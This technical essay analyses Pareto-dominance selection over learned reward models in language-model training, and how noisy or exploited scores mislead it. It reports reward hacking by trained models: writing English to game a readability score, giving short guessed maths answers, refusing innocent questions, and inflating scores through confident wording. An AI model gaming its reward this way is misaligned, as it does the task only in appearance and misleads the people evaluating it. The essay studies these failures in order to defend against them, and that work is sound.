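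Exploiting one reward model can also make a real trade-off look like dominance. Suppose a fifth response, F, is a polite refusal with true scores of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. F is the least helpful and most harmless of the five, so it is incomparable with the other four. If the helpfulness model gives it 1.2, F appears to dominate them all, and the pipeline creates four wrong pairs that train the policy to refuse. An exploit is therefore most dangerous in a response that already does well on the other criteria.

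For a response that is average on both criteria, the damage falls between these extremes. In a group of 16 with unrelated criteria and otherwise correct scores, such a response would truly dominate 3.75 others on average, and 3.75 would dominate it. If it gets the top helpfulness score by mistake, it appears to dominate 7.5 others on average, half of them falsely, and none appears to dominate it. A large enough error would let it beat all 15 others on a weighted sum, so requiring dominance halves its wins.

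Pareto dominance protects against a candidate that exploits one reward model only if the exploit lowers the candidate's score on another criterion. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a rewritten prompt that raised the measured quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording. The system's precision in identifying defects did not improve. If precision had stayed the same, the new prompt would have dominated the old one.

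### How much error chance selection lets in

Selection favours overrated candidates even when no one is trying to exploit a reward model. Suppose a group has 16 candidates scored on two criteria, and all true scores and errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

A learned score is the sum of a true score and an error, each with standard deviation 1, so its own standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal values averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top learned score on one criterion averages 2.50. The true score and the error each contribute half of this, or 1.25, because they vary equally. The top scorer's true score on the other criterion averages zero, because the criteria are unrelated, and its true total therefore averages 1.25.

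If the pipeline instead picks the candidate with the highest sum of both scores, the sum has a standard deviation of 2 and the winner's sum averages 3.53. Half of that average is true quality and half is error.

| Candidate | Average true total | Average total error |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer on one criterion | 1.25 | 1.25, all on that criterion |
| All members of the front | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Highest sum of learned scores | 1.77 | 1.77, or 0.88 on each criterion |
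| Truly best candidate | 2.50 | 0 |

The candidate with the highest summed score has more total error than the top scorer on a single criterion, but it is also a better candidate. The top scorer on a single criterion has a true total below the group average about 17% of the time, compared with 6% for the candidate with the highest sum. The single-criterion winner's error is also concentrated on one criterion, as one would expect of a candidate that exploits one reward model.

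In this model, a higher learned score is always better evidence of quality. This may not be true if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about selecting candidates whose learned score exceeds some threshold. Both assume that errors are independent of true quality:

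- If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality has much lighter tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the selected candidates falls back to that of a random candidate.
- If the errors have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit on true quality, the average true quality of the selected candidates grows without limit.

The first result holds because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, which is unrelated to quality. Rare, large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose 99% of the scores on a criterion are correct and 1% are too high by 10, which gives the errors roughly the same variance as before. In a group of 16 candidates, the top scorer's true score on that criterion averages 1.51, better than the 1.25 with normal errors, because most groups contain no errors. With 256 candidates, 92% of groups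 contain at least one error, and the average falls to 0.83, compared with 2.00 for normal errors. Generating more candidates can therefore make selection worse, and the standard deviation of the errors does not indicate when this will happen.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. The search found no sequence that scored more than about 1.9 points above the average for ordinary text. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, at least in these models.

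Light tails are not enough if errors depend on true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably do. They give an example in which true scores are normal, and the reward model makes errors only on candidates within one standard deviation of the average. The highest learned scores then nearly all belong to these middling candidates. However strict the selection, their average true score levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but among middling candidates the better ones still need smaller errors to reach a high score.)

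Dominance limits how much a candidate can gain from a huge error, because once the candidate has the top score on a criterion, raising that score further changes none of its dominance relations. In a weighted sum, an error of 10 would usually make the candidate the sole winner, but under dominance the candidate shares the front with the other nondominated candidates.

### Dominance ignores scale but not wrong rankings

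The scale of the scores matters a great deal in ordinary training on several rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed what happens when GRPO adds up several rewards and standardises the sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σ_i / σ,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model learns almost entirely from the reward that varies more.

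In one test of this, language models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a learned measure of translation accuracy and an automatic readability score as rewards. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In at least one example, the model wrote English instead of Japanese, since an English sentence contains no difficult Japanese words to lower the readability score. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

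The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. It reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. In the Japanese test, a language-model judge preferred its translations to the original model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. Ordinary GRPO with a large penalty for text in the wrong language worked better against this particular exploit, reducing non-Chinese outputs to 1.2%.

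Dominance needs no such rescaling because it uses only the order of the candidates on each criterion, but that order can also be wrong. If the readability score ranks an English sentence above every Japanese translation, that sentence is on the front whether its lead is 0.01 or 100. Ignoring scale also gives tiny differences full weight, so if the candidates are about equally readable and their scores differ mainly by error, the error can decide which of them dominate. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in MO-GRPO, whose equal weighting can cause problems when some reward models are less reliable than others.

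### Multi-reward hacking

Even with exact scores, a model can optimise an easy criterion at the expense of an important one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study cases where combining rewards causes this failure. They say that a combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, another policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true reward.

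Their theory considers a primary reward, such as correctness, and an easier auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The model can choose between two kinds of response:

- An auxiliary-favouring response always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability η.
- A primary-favouring response earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

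If the training reward is the sum of the two scores, the auxiliary-favouring response scores higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) on average. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, its average is 1.10, compared with 1.01 for the other response. If correctness accounts for 90% of the true reward and brevity for 10%, their average true rewards are 0.19 and 0.83 respectively, so the response with the higher sum is much worse.

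Li, Woo and colleagues prove that a policy following GRPO's average updates always converges to the auxiliary-favouring response in this model when η and ρ are below 1, even if it starts out strongly preferring the primary-favouring response. This holds for any scoring rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the score when a reward is added, and gives some credit when only one is earned.

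They then trained Qwen models on maths problems with a reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for either a response under 200 tokens or a negative final answer. A negative answer was correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
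|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With the summed brevity reward, both models ended up giving nine-token answers that were mostly guesses. MO-GRPO did no better, probably because the problem was that one reward was much easier to earn, not that the rewards differed in scale. Both were 0 or 1.

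A small weight on the auxiliary reward often failed too, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of eight responses is correct and only one is short, the short response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity is worth 0.1 or 1. The choice of weight therefore has no effect on hard problems.

The successful defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when a response also earns the primary one. In the experiments, a correct but long response gets 0.5, a correct and short one gets 1, and any incorrect one gets 0. Compared with training for correctness alone, this shortened responses by 33% in the smaller model and 44% in the larger one, but lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 5 percentage points.

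To choose the primary reward automatically, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward whose copy moves least from the starting model, measured per token. The idea is that exploiting a reward usually requires strange new behaviour, such as giving the same answer to every question. In the main experiments, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness.

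Li, Woo and colleagues did not test dominance, and their rewards were simple rules, not learned scores. But non-dominated sorting shares the feature that causes trouble in their theory, because it gives the same rank to a short wrong answer and a long correct one when neither dominates the other, even though the short wrong answer is easier to produce. Their proof does not cover ranks, which depend on the rest of the group, but the same reasoning suggests that ranks would favour the easier response. They also note that Pareto optimality among the rewards is not sufficient when success depends on an unknown true reward.

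The failure is not inevitable. ParetoPO also combines correctness with an easier criterion, economical tool use, and its published model became more accurate.

### From lucky errors to learned exploits

The top-scoring response in a group of 16 may rank first only because of a lucky error in its reward score. Training can then make similar responses more common. If 1% of a policy's responses exploit the reward model, 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one such response. If training raises the rate to 20%, 97% of groups do. The reward model's average error on the policy's responses also rises, so an estimate made from the original responses is too low.

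Whether a reward model's error becomes a consistent behaviour depends on what causes the error, and in particular on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm in best-of-N selection, because it changes no ranking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization occurs in reinforcement learning, in DPO and when selecting among finished responses, so avoiding reinforcement learning does not eliminate the problem.

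A penalty for moving away from the starting model may not eliminate exploitation of the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. These policies produce an extremely overrated response on rare occasions and otherwise behave normally.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, an average of other automatic quality measures first rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the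 proxy point.

The best combination of levels for the two rewards differed from their separate proxy points, apparently because the rewards were correlated. Holding both rewards at the combined proxy points gave better results than holding them at the separate ones, and setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. This was a small case study with an old model and no human ratings.

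If learned criteria generally have proxy points, dominance has a basic weakness in long training runs because it always treats a higher score as better. Beyond the proxy points, a policy that scores higher on both criteria may actually be worse on both.

That situation is much more dangerous than an exploit of one model. Return to the example where true scores and errors all have variance 1, and suppose a trick adds an amount g to a response's scores without improving it. The learned score difference between two responses has a standard deviation of 2, so the response appears to dominate a random rival with these probabilities:

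- **Trick affects one criterion:** Φ(g/2) × 1/2
- **Trick affects both criteria:** Φ(g/2)²

Without the trick, the probability that the response dominates another is 25%. With g = 2, it rises to 42% if the trick affects one criterion and 71% if it affects both. With g = 4, it rises to 49% and 96%. If the trick affects only one criterion, the probability cannot exceed 50%, because the response still has to win on the other without help. This limit does not apply when the trick affects both, and adding criteria does not help if the trick raises every score.

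Confident wording and neat formatting could work this way, as the evidence on halo suggests. The lists that became common in the outputs of Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue policies may be another example, although that experiment used only one criterion. No dominance rule can distinguish this kind of exploit from real improvement, because both produce the same scores.

### Errors that do little harm or even help

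Not every error leads to exploitation. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which responses become more probable when a policy trains on imperfect rewards. Their mathematical model has a single prompt and a simplified policy. They identify two kinds of error that usually do little harm:

- **The response still scores below the policy's average.** Training generally does not make such a response more common, so its exact score matters little.
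- **The policy almost never produces the response.** Its score then has very little influence on training.

The second result does not rule out rare exploits. In the proof, an error stays harmless for longer only if the affected response is exponentially less likely at the start. Li, Woo and colleagues found that behaviours that were very unlikely at first could take over once training started to reward them.

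Some reward errors can speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was initially more likely than the best one, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and improved little for a long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 made the policy move directly to the best one.

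A similar effect appeared when Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two formatting instructions. Giving half credit for each instruction could cause the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. Dominance is closer to half credit, because a response that follows one instruction is on the Pareto front when no response in its group follows both.

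They also tried measuring a reward model's accuracy without counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scored below the policy's average. This usually made accuracy a better predictor of how much the reward model would improve a language model, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

Under dominance, an error is comparably harmless if it neither puts a bad candidate on the front nor pushes a good one off it. An error of up to 0.5 in D's helpfulness score would have met this condition. The theory covers training on the scores themselves, though, so its results may not hold exactly for training on ranks.

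### Remedies against extreme candidates

The simplest remedy is to reject any candidate that scores below a minimum on some criterion, then find the Pareto front of the remaining candidates. In the earlier example, a minimum harmlessness score of 0.3 removes D. Some training methods apply a similar idea to whole policies. For instance, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for secondary learned rewards while maximising a primary one.

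Scores from reward models trained on preferences include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so one minimum score cannot suit every prompt. A developer can remove the constant by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and then set a minimum for the difference.

Errors near the minimum also matter. If true scores and errors have equal variance and the minimum is the average score, a quarter of the candidates that pass have true scores below it. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) shows how much damage such errors can do. It simulates choices between ten policies for a submarine that aims to collect treasure quickly. One rule chooses the policy with the most treasure among those that meet a time limit.

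When every estimate was too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still made the right choice every time, but the rule with a time limit made many mistakes. In one case, a policy that narrowly missed the limit rose from eighth place to first. When the overestimates differed between policies, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but far fewer than the time-limit rule. A minimum is therefore safer when it is set low to remove terrible candidates than when it is used as a precise standard. Setting it on an important criterion also stops good scores on easier criteria from compensating for failure there, much as Trust-Anchored Gating does.

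A pipeline can also break ties among the members of the front by ranking them by a weighted sum of their scores, as ParetoPO does within each rank. If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the highest sum in the whole group is always on the front, because any candidate that dominated it would have a higher sum. A pipeline that keeps only the top candidate would therefore make the same choice without comparing candidates for dominance. In the example with 16 candidates, choosing by weighted sum raises the average true total from 1.13 for a front member to 1.77.

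Weighted sums bring back the problem of scale, however, because a score that is too high by 10 will usually win the tie-break. Adding each candidate's ranks on the criteria avoids this, but the ranks have to come from the whole group. If they come only from the front, and there are two criteria and no tied scores, every candidate has the same rank sum, because the order on one criterion is the reverse of the order on the other. In the four-candidate example, the whole-group ranks add up to 4 for B and 5 each for C and D, so B wins. B is much better than D, though it is not the best candidate.

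A cap on each criterion treats all scores above a certain level as equal. If the cap on helpfulness is 0.7, D's score falls from 1.1 to 0.7, level with B's. B is more harmless, so it now dominates D under the usual definition, but not under the stricter rule of Shan and colleagues, which requires a lead on every criterion. Compressing large scores with a smooth curve would have no effect under either definition, because D would still score highest on helpfulness.

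Proxy points could guide the choice of caps, but finding them requires some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues measured them for policies' average scores, and a suitable cap for single responses may be different. Caps also hide real differences among the best candidates. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about bounded rewards, which can prevent the worst effects of heavy-tailed errors but give the wrong incentives if true quality is also heavy-tailed.

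In NSGA-II, a developer can also stop giving the ends of each front an infinite crowding distance. Extreme candidates would then have to compete for places when their front is too large to fit in the next generation, and they would lose their automatic advantage over others from the same front when parents are chosen. But they would still have the best rank, so they would survive whenever the whole front fits and would still beat candidates from lower fronts.

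All three remedies work best when an exploit produces an extreme score on one criterion or a poor score on another. A response whose confident wording moderately raises its score on every criterion can meet the minimums, win the tie-break and stay below the caps.

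## Checking the selected candidates against independent judgement

Minimums, tie-breaks and caps all rely on the learned scores, so a front can still be wrong after a developer has applied all of them. To find out whether the selected candidates are good, the developer has to compare them again using judgements that weren't used to select them.

### Three errors to look for

Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, distinguishes three errors that noise can cause. All three occur in the earlier example, where the true front was A and C but the learned front was B, C and D:

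- **Wrongful inclusion:** the front contains a candidate that another one truly dominates, such as B or D.
- **Wrongful exclusion:** the front lacks a candidate that no other truly dominates, such as A.
- **Wrongful choice:** a user picks the wrong member of the front because its scores mislead. Someone who weighs the two criteria equally would pick B, which has the highest learned total (1.3). But B's true total is only 1.0, and C's is 1.2.

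The third error can happen even when the front has exactly the right members.

*Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) uses a misclassification rate that can summarise the first two. It is the share of candidates that belong to only one of the predicted and true fronts. Here it is 75%, because only C is classified correctly. The rate doesn't distinguish a candidate that narrowly misses the true front from one as bad as D.

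Even a very small scoring error can put a poor candidate on the front. Suppose X has true scores of 0.90 and 0.10, and Y has 0.91 and 0.90. An error of +0.02 on X's first score puts X on the front beside Y, although X is far worse on the second criterion. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves more generally that a front based on limited data can approximate all the truly Pareto-optimal solutions and still contain others that are close to optimal on only some criteria. The paper calls for a procedure to identify these other solutions.

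### Why the selection scores cannot certify the result

Branke's demonstration uses R2, a standard quality measure. R2 takes many hypothetical users who weigh the criteria differently and averages the best score the front offers each user. In Branke's alternative, nR2, each user chooses by the observed scores, but the measure uses the true value of what they chose.

Suppose three users each choose one of the four candidates. One cares only about helpfulness, one only about harmlessness, and one about the average of the two. They choose D (1.1), C (0.8) and B (0.65) based on the learned scores, so the front appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The true values of these choices are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.53. Even with perfect information about all four candidates, the users could have averaged at most 0.80.

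Branke took one artificial set of candidates and added random errors of up to η in either direction to both scores. Lower values are better in this table:

| Noise η | R2, observed | nR2, true value of choices | R2c, observed | nR2c, true value of choices | IGD+, observed | nIGD+, true value of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 1.108 | 1.115 | 6.42 | 6.44 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 1.056 | 1.169 | 6.11 | 6.87 |
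| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 0.972 | 1.228 | 5.52 | 8.17 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 0.837 | 1.334 | 4.23 | 8.32 |

The first pair of measures applies if users add up weighted scores, and the second applies if they judge a candidate by its worst weighted criterion. The third pair measures how far the candidates fall short of target points on the true front.

As the noise rises from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 appears to improve by 45%, although the candidates do not change. The true value of the users' choices gets worse on all three measures, including by 3.5% on nR2 and 29% on nIGD+. Many papers evaluate the returned candidates only by their true scores. This evaluation would give the same result at every noise level, so it would not show the harm done by misleading scores.

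This is a small constructed example, but the bias is general. Selection favours overrated candidates, so the scores used to select a front should not also be used to validate it.

### A front that disappeared on re-measurement

Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, encountered the same bias in a laboratory. They used an evolutionary algorithm to shape ultrafast laser pulses with 80 adjustable settings, aiming to produce as many ions as possible from nitromethane while keeping the pulse intensity low. The algorithm kept each surviving pulse's original measurement, even when noise had made the pulse look better than it was.

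The original front dominated the results for unshaped pulses. When Shir and colleagues measured the selected pulses again, the averages formed a much worse front that no longer did. The most attractive compromise on the original front appeared to be an outlier caused by a single lucky measurement. It had also pushed out other pulses in the same region, where earlier experiments had repeatedly found good solutions.

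Their simulations also sometimes produced fronts that looked evenly spread but consisted of a few clusters of nearly identical candidates, which noise had scattered along the front. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) describes a related failure, in which a search that treated the observed front as the true one used its evaluation budget "trying to optimize noise" and found a clumped set of solutions.

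In a second, more stable laboratory experiment, Shir and colleagues measured the surviving pulses again every ten generations. This sometimes sharply reduced the measured hypervolume, because overrated pulses lost their inflated scores. But the final front held up on re-measurement, and its hypervolume was 24.5% larger than that of the unshaped pulses.

Measuring the candidates again exposed the problem because the noise changed each time. A deterministic reward model gives the same candidate the same score every time, so rescoring would reproduce the same overly favourable Pareto front. A developer therefore needs to check the candidates against a different source of judgement.

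### A procedure for checking

1. Record the selected front and the dominance claims behind it before collecting any new judgements.
2. Rescore the candidates with reward models or judges that had no role in training or selection.
3. Have people label the top scorer on each criterion.
4. Have them label a random sample of the dominance claims, one criterion at a time, without seeing the learned scores.
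5. Have them label a random sample of the rejected candidates.
6. Report how many claims survived, failed or remained undecided.

Rescoring comes first because it takes little enough compute to cover every candidate. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) compared methods for training language models to make different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness by rescoring each method's front with one held-out reward model per criterion. Their own method still had the best front. The front of Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to aim for reward values written in its prompt, fell well inside the others. They attribute this to the method's close dependence on the particular reward models used in training.

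The held-out scores also showed that policies from every method refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a large weight. The training reward model rewarded these refusals but the held-out one penalised them, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both criteria. This happened on HH-RLHF, a dataset of general conversations. A check on BeaverTails alone would have missed the problem, because the questions there were harmful and refusal was correct.

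When two reward models disagree, someone has to read the responses to find out which one is wrong. Agreement does not prove that both are right, because reward models share errors. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge model is not used in training, so the policy cannot learn to exploit it directly. The judge could still make the same mistakes as the training reward.

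Human labelling should start with the top scorer on each objective, because these candidates are on the front however wrong their scores are. In the example with four candidates, this means checking D's helpfulness and C's harmlessness. The first check reveals the error in D's score but not that A is missing from the front, so the procedure also samples rejected candidates.

Reviewers need to compare a rejected candidate with every member of the front. If none of them truly dominates it, it may have been wrongly excluded, although another rejected candidate could still dominate it. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen rejects and find none that were wrongly excluded, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful exclusion is below about 5%. If the pipeline rejected 10,000 candidates, hundreds could still have been wrongly excluded. Also checking the candidates that lost by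 the smallest margins would find more mistakes, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the rate.

The share of dominance claims that people confirm also depends on how accurate their labels are. If each label is correct 80% of the time, people using one label per criterion would confirm a true dominance on two criteria only 64% of the time. Using the majority of three independent labels on each criterion would raise this to about 80%.

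Published evaluations often report averages instead of counting the dominance claims that independent judgement confirms. For example, *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives average scores from both its reward models and a language-model judge, along with several measures of the front's quality. Averages are useful for comparing policies, but they can hide many failed claims about individual responses. The averages that Li, Zhang and colleagues reported for SIPO's selected responses have the same limitation.

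### Keeping the failures in the report

Reporting the quality of only the candidates that pass the check overstates the result, as *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) explains. A user who chose from the original front could have picked one that failed. Deleting the failures also rewards a method for submitting as many candidates as possible and using the test data to select among them.

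Their remedy is to calculate two hypervolumes on the test data, an optimistic one from the best of the originally selected candidates and a pessimistic one from the worst. The gap between them shows how badly the front held up. They tried this on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, using a credit dataset with precision and recall as the two criteria:

| Settings searched | Hypervolume on selection data | Optimistic, test data | Pessimistic, test data |
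|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

As the search grew from 200 to 500 settings, the front improved on the selection data, but its pessimistic hypervolume fell. The longer search found some better models, but it also added models that did well only on the selection data.

A developer may still want to remove the failures before release. Doing so makes the labels part of the selection process, so certifying the new front requires fresh labels.

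### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that policy A is both more helpful and more harmless than policy B. For each prompt, one person sees both policies' responses, without knowing which is which, and chooses the more helpful one. A different person chooses the more harmless one. A passes on a criterion if it wins significantly more than half of the comparisons in a one-sided test at the 5% level. As in the conjunction test, A has to pass on both criteria.

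If people truly prefer A with probability 0.65 on each criterion, an 80% chance of passing both requires a √0.8 = 89.4% chance of passing each. The usual normal approximation gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 1.25 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15)² ≈ 90.

Here 1.645 is the threshold for the 5% test, 1.25 is the normal value for 89.4%, and 0.15 is A's advantage over an even split. The developer therefore needs about 90 independent labels per criterion, or 180 in total. In an exact test with 91 labels, A would need at least 54 wins.

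The number of labels calculated for one criterion is too small for two. About 67 labels give an 80% chance of passing on one criterion but only a 64% chance of passing on both. In a medical example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, requiring success on two outcomes raises the number of participants from 64 to 83 per group.

The strength of the preference matters much more than the number of criteria. This table gives the approximate number of labels per criterion for an 80% chance of confirming all of them:

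| True preference for A | 1 criterion | 2 criteria | 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 830 | 1,120 |
| 60% | 150 | 210 | 280 |
| 65% | 67 | 90 | 120 |
| 80% | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Labels on the same prompt are usually correlated, so they add less information than labels on new prompts. With m labels per prompt and a correlation of c between them, the required number of labels rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. Three labels per prompt with a correlation of 0.5 would double the number required to 180 per criterion, spread over 60 prompts.

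Small human checks often cannot settle the question. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, sensibly uses automatic evaluators that were not part of training. But its human check covers only 30 prompts, and one of the paper's authors labelled each comparison once. With 30 labels and no ties, A needs 20 wins to pass. If the true rate of preference for A is 65%, A has about a 51% chance of passing on one criterion and 26% on two.

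### When there are too few labels

If policy A wins 36 of 60 comparisons, the one-sided p-value is about 0.08, and the true rate at which A is preferred could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. This result doesn't confirm that A is better or show that the policies are equal, so the simplest response is to report the comparison as undecided. Adding labels and retesting until A passes would raise the false-positive rate, so a larger sample needs either a size fixed in advance or a test designed for repeated checks.

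Branke suggests that omitting very uncertain candidates from the set offered to users can help, even if they appear non-dominated, because their true scores may be much worse. This makes sense when other good options are available. The developer should still count these candidates as undecided when reporting the check.

Pooling labels over prompts makes better use of a small budget. Confirming a 65% preference between two particular responses would take 90 people per criterion, which is rarely worth the cost. The same number of labels spread over 90 prompts can support a conclusion about two policies. But the average can hide differences between types of prompt. If people prefer A 85% of the time on ordinary questions and 45% of the time on medical ones, an equal mix gives 65%, even though people slightly prefer B on the medical questions. Prompts where a mistake would be serious need their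 own sample.

A language-model judge can extend the human labels if the developer corrects for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For dominance claims, p is the share the judge confirms, q₁ is the share of true claims it confirms, and q₀ is the share of false claims it rejects. People label a smaller set of claims to estimate q₀ and q₁. If the judge confirms half of several thousand claims, with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, the corrected survival rate is only 33%, because many of the confirmed claims are false.

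With 100 human-labelled claims of each kind, true and false, the 95% interval for this rate runs from about 22% to 43%. Labelling more claims with the judge would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating q₀ and q₁. The correction still works if the share of true claims changes, but not if the judge's error rates do, so the human-labelled claims should come from the current policy.

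Sometimes people cannot judge a criterion reliably within the available budget. Long-term educational benefit, for example, may not be visible in a single response. The developer can drop such a criterion from the comparison, but fewer criteria make false dominance more likely, and a candidate that was worse only on the dropped criterion may now appear to dominate. The developer should therefore decide whether to drop the criterion before seeing the results, repeat the selection without it, and claim dominance only on the remaining criteria.
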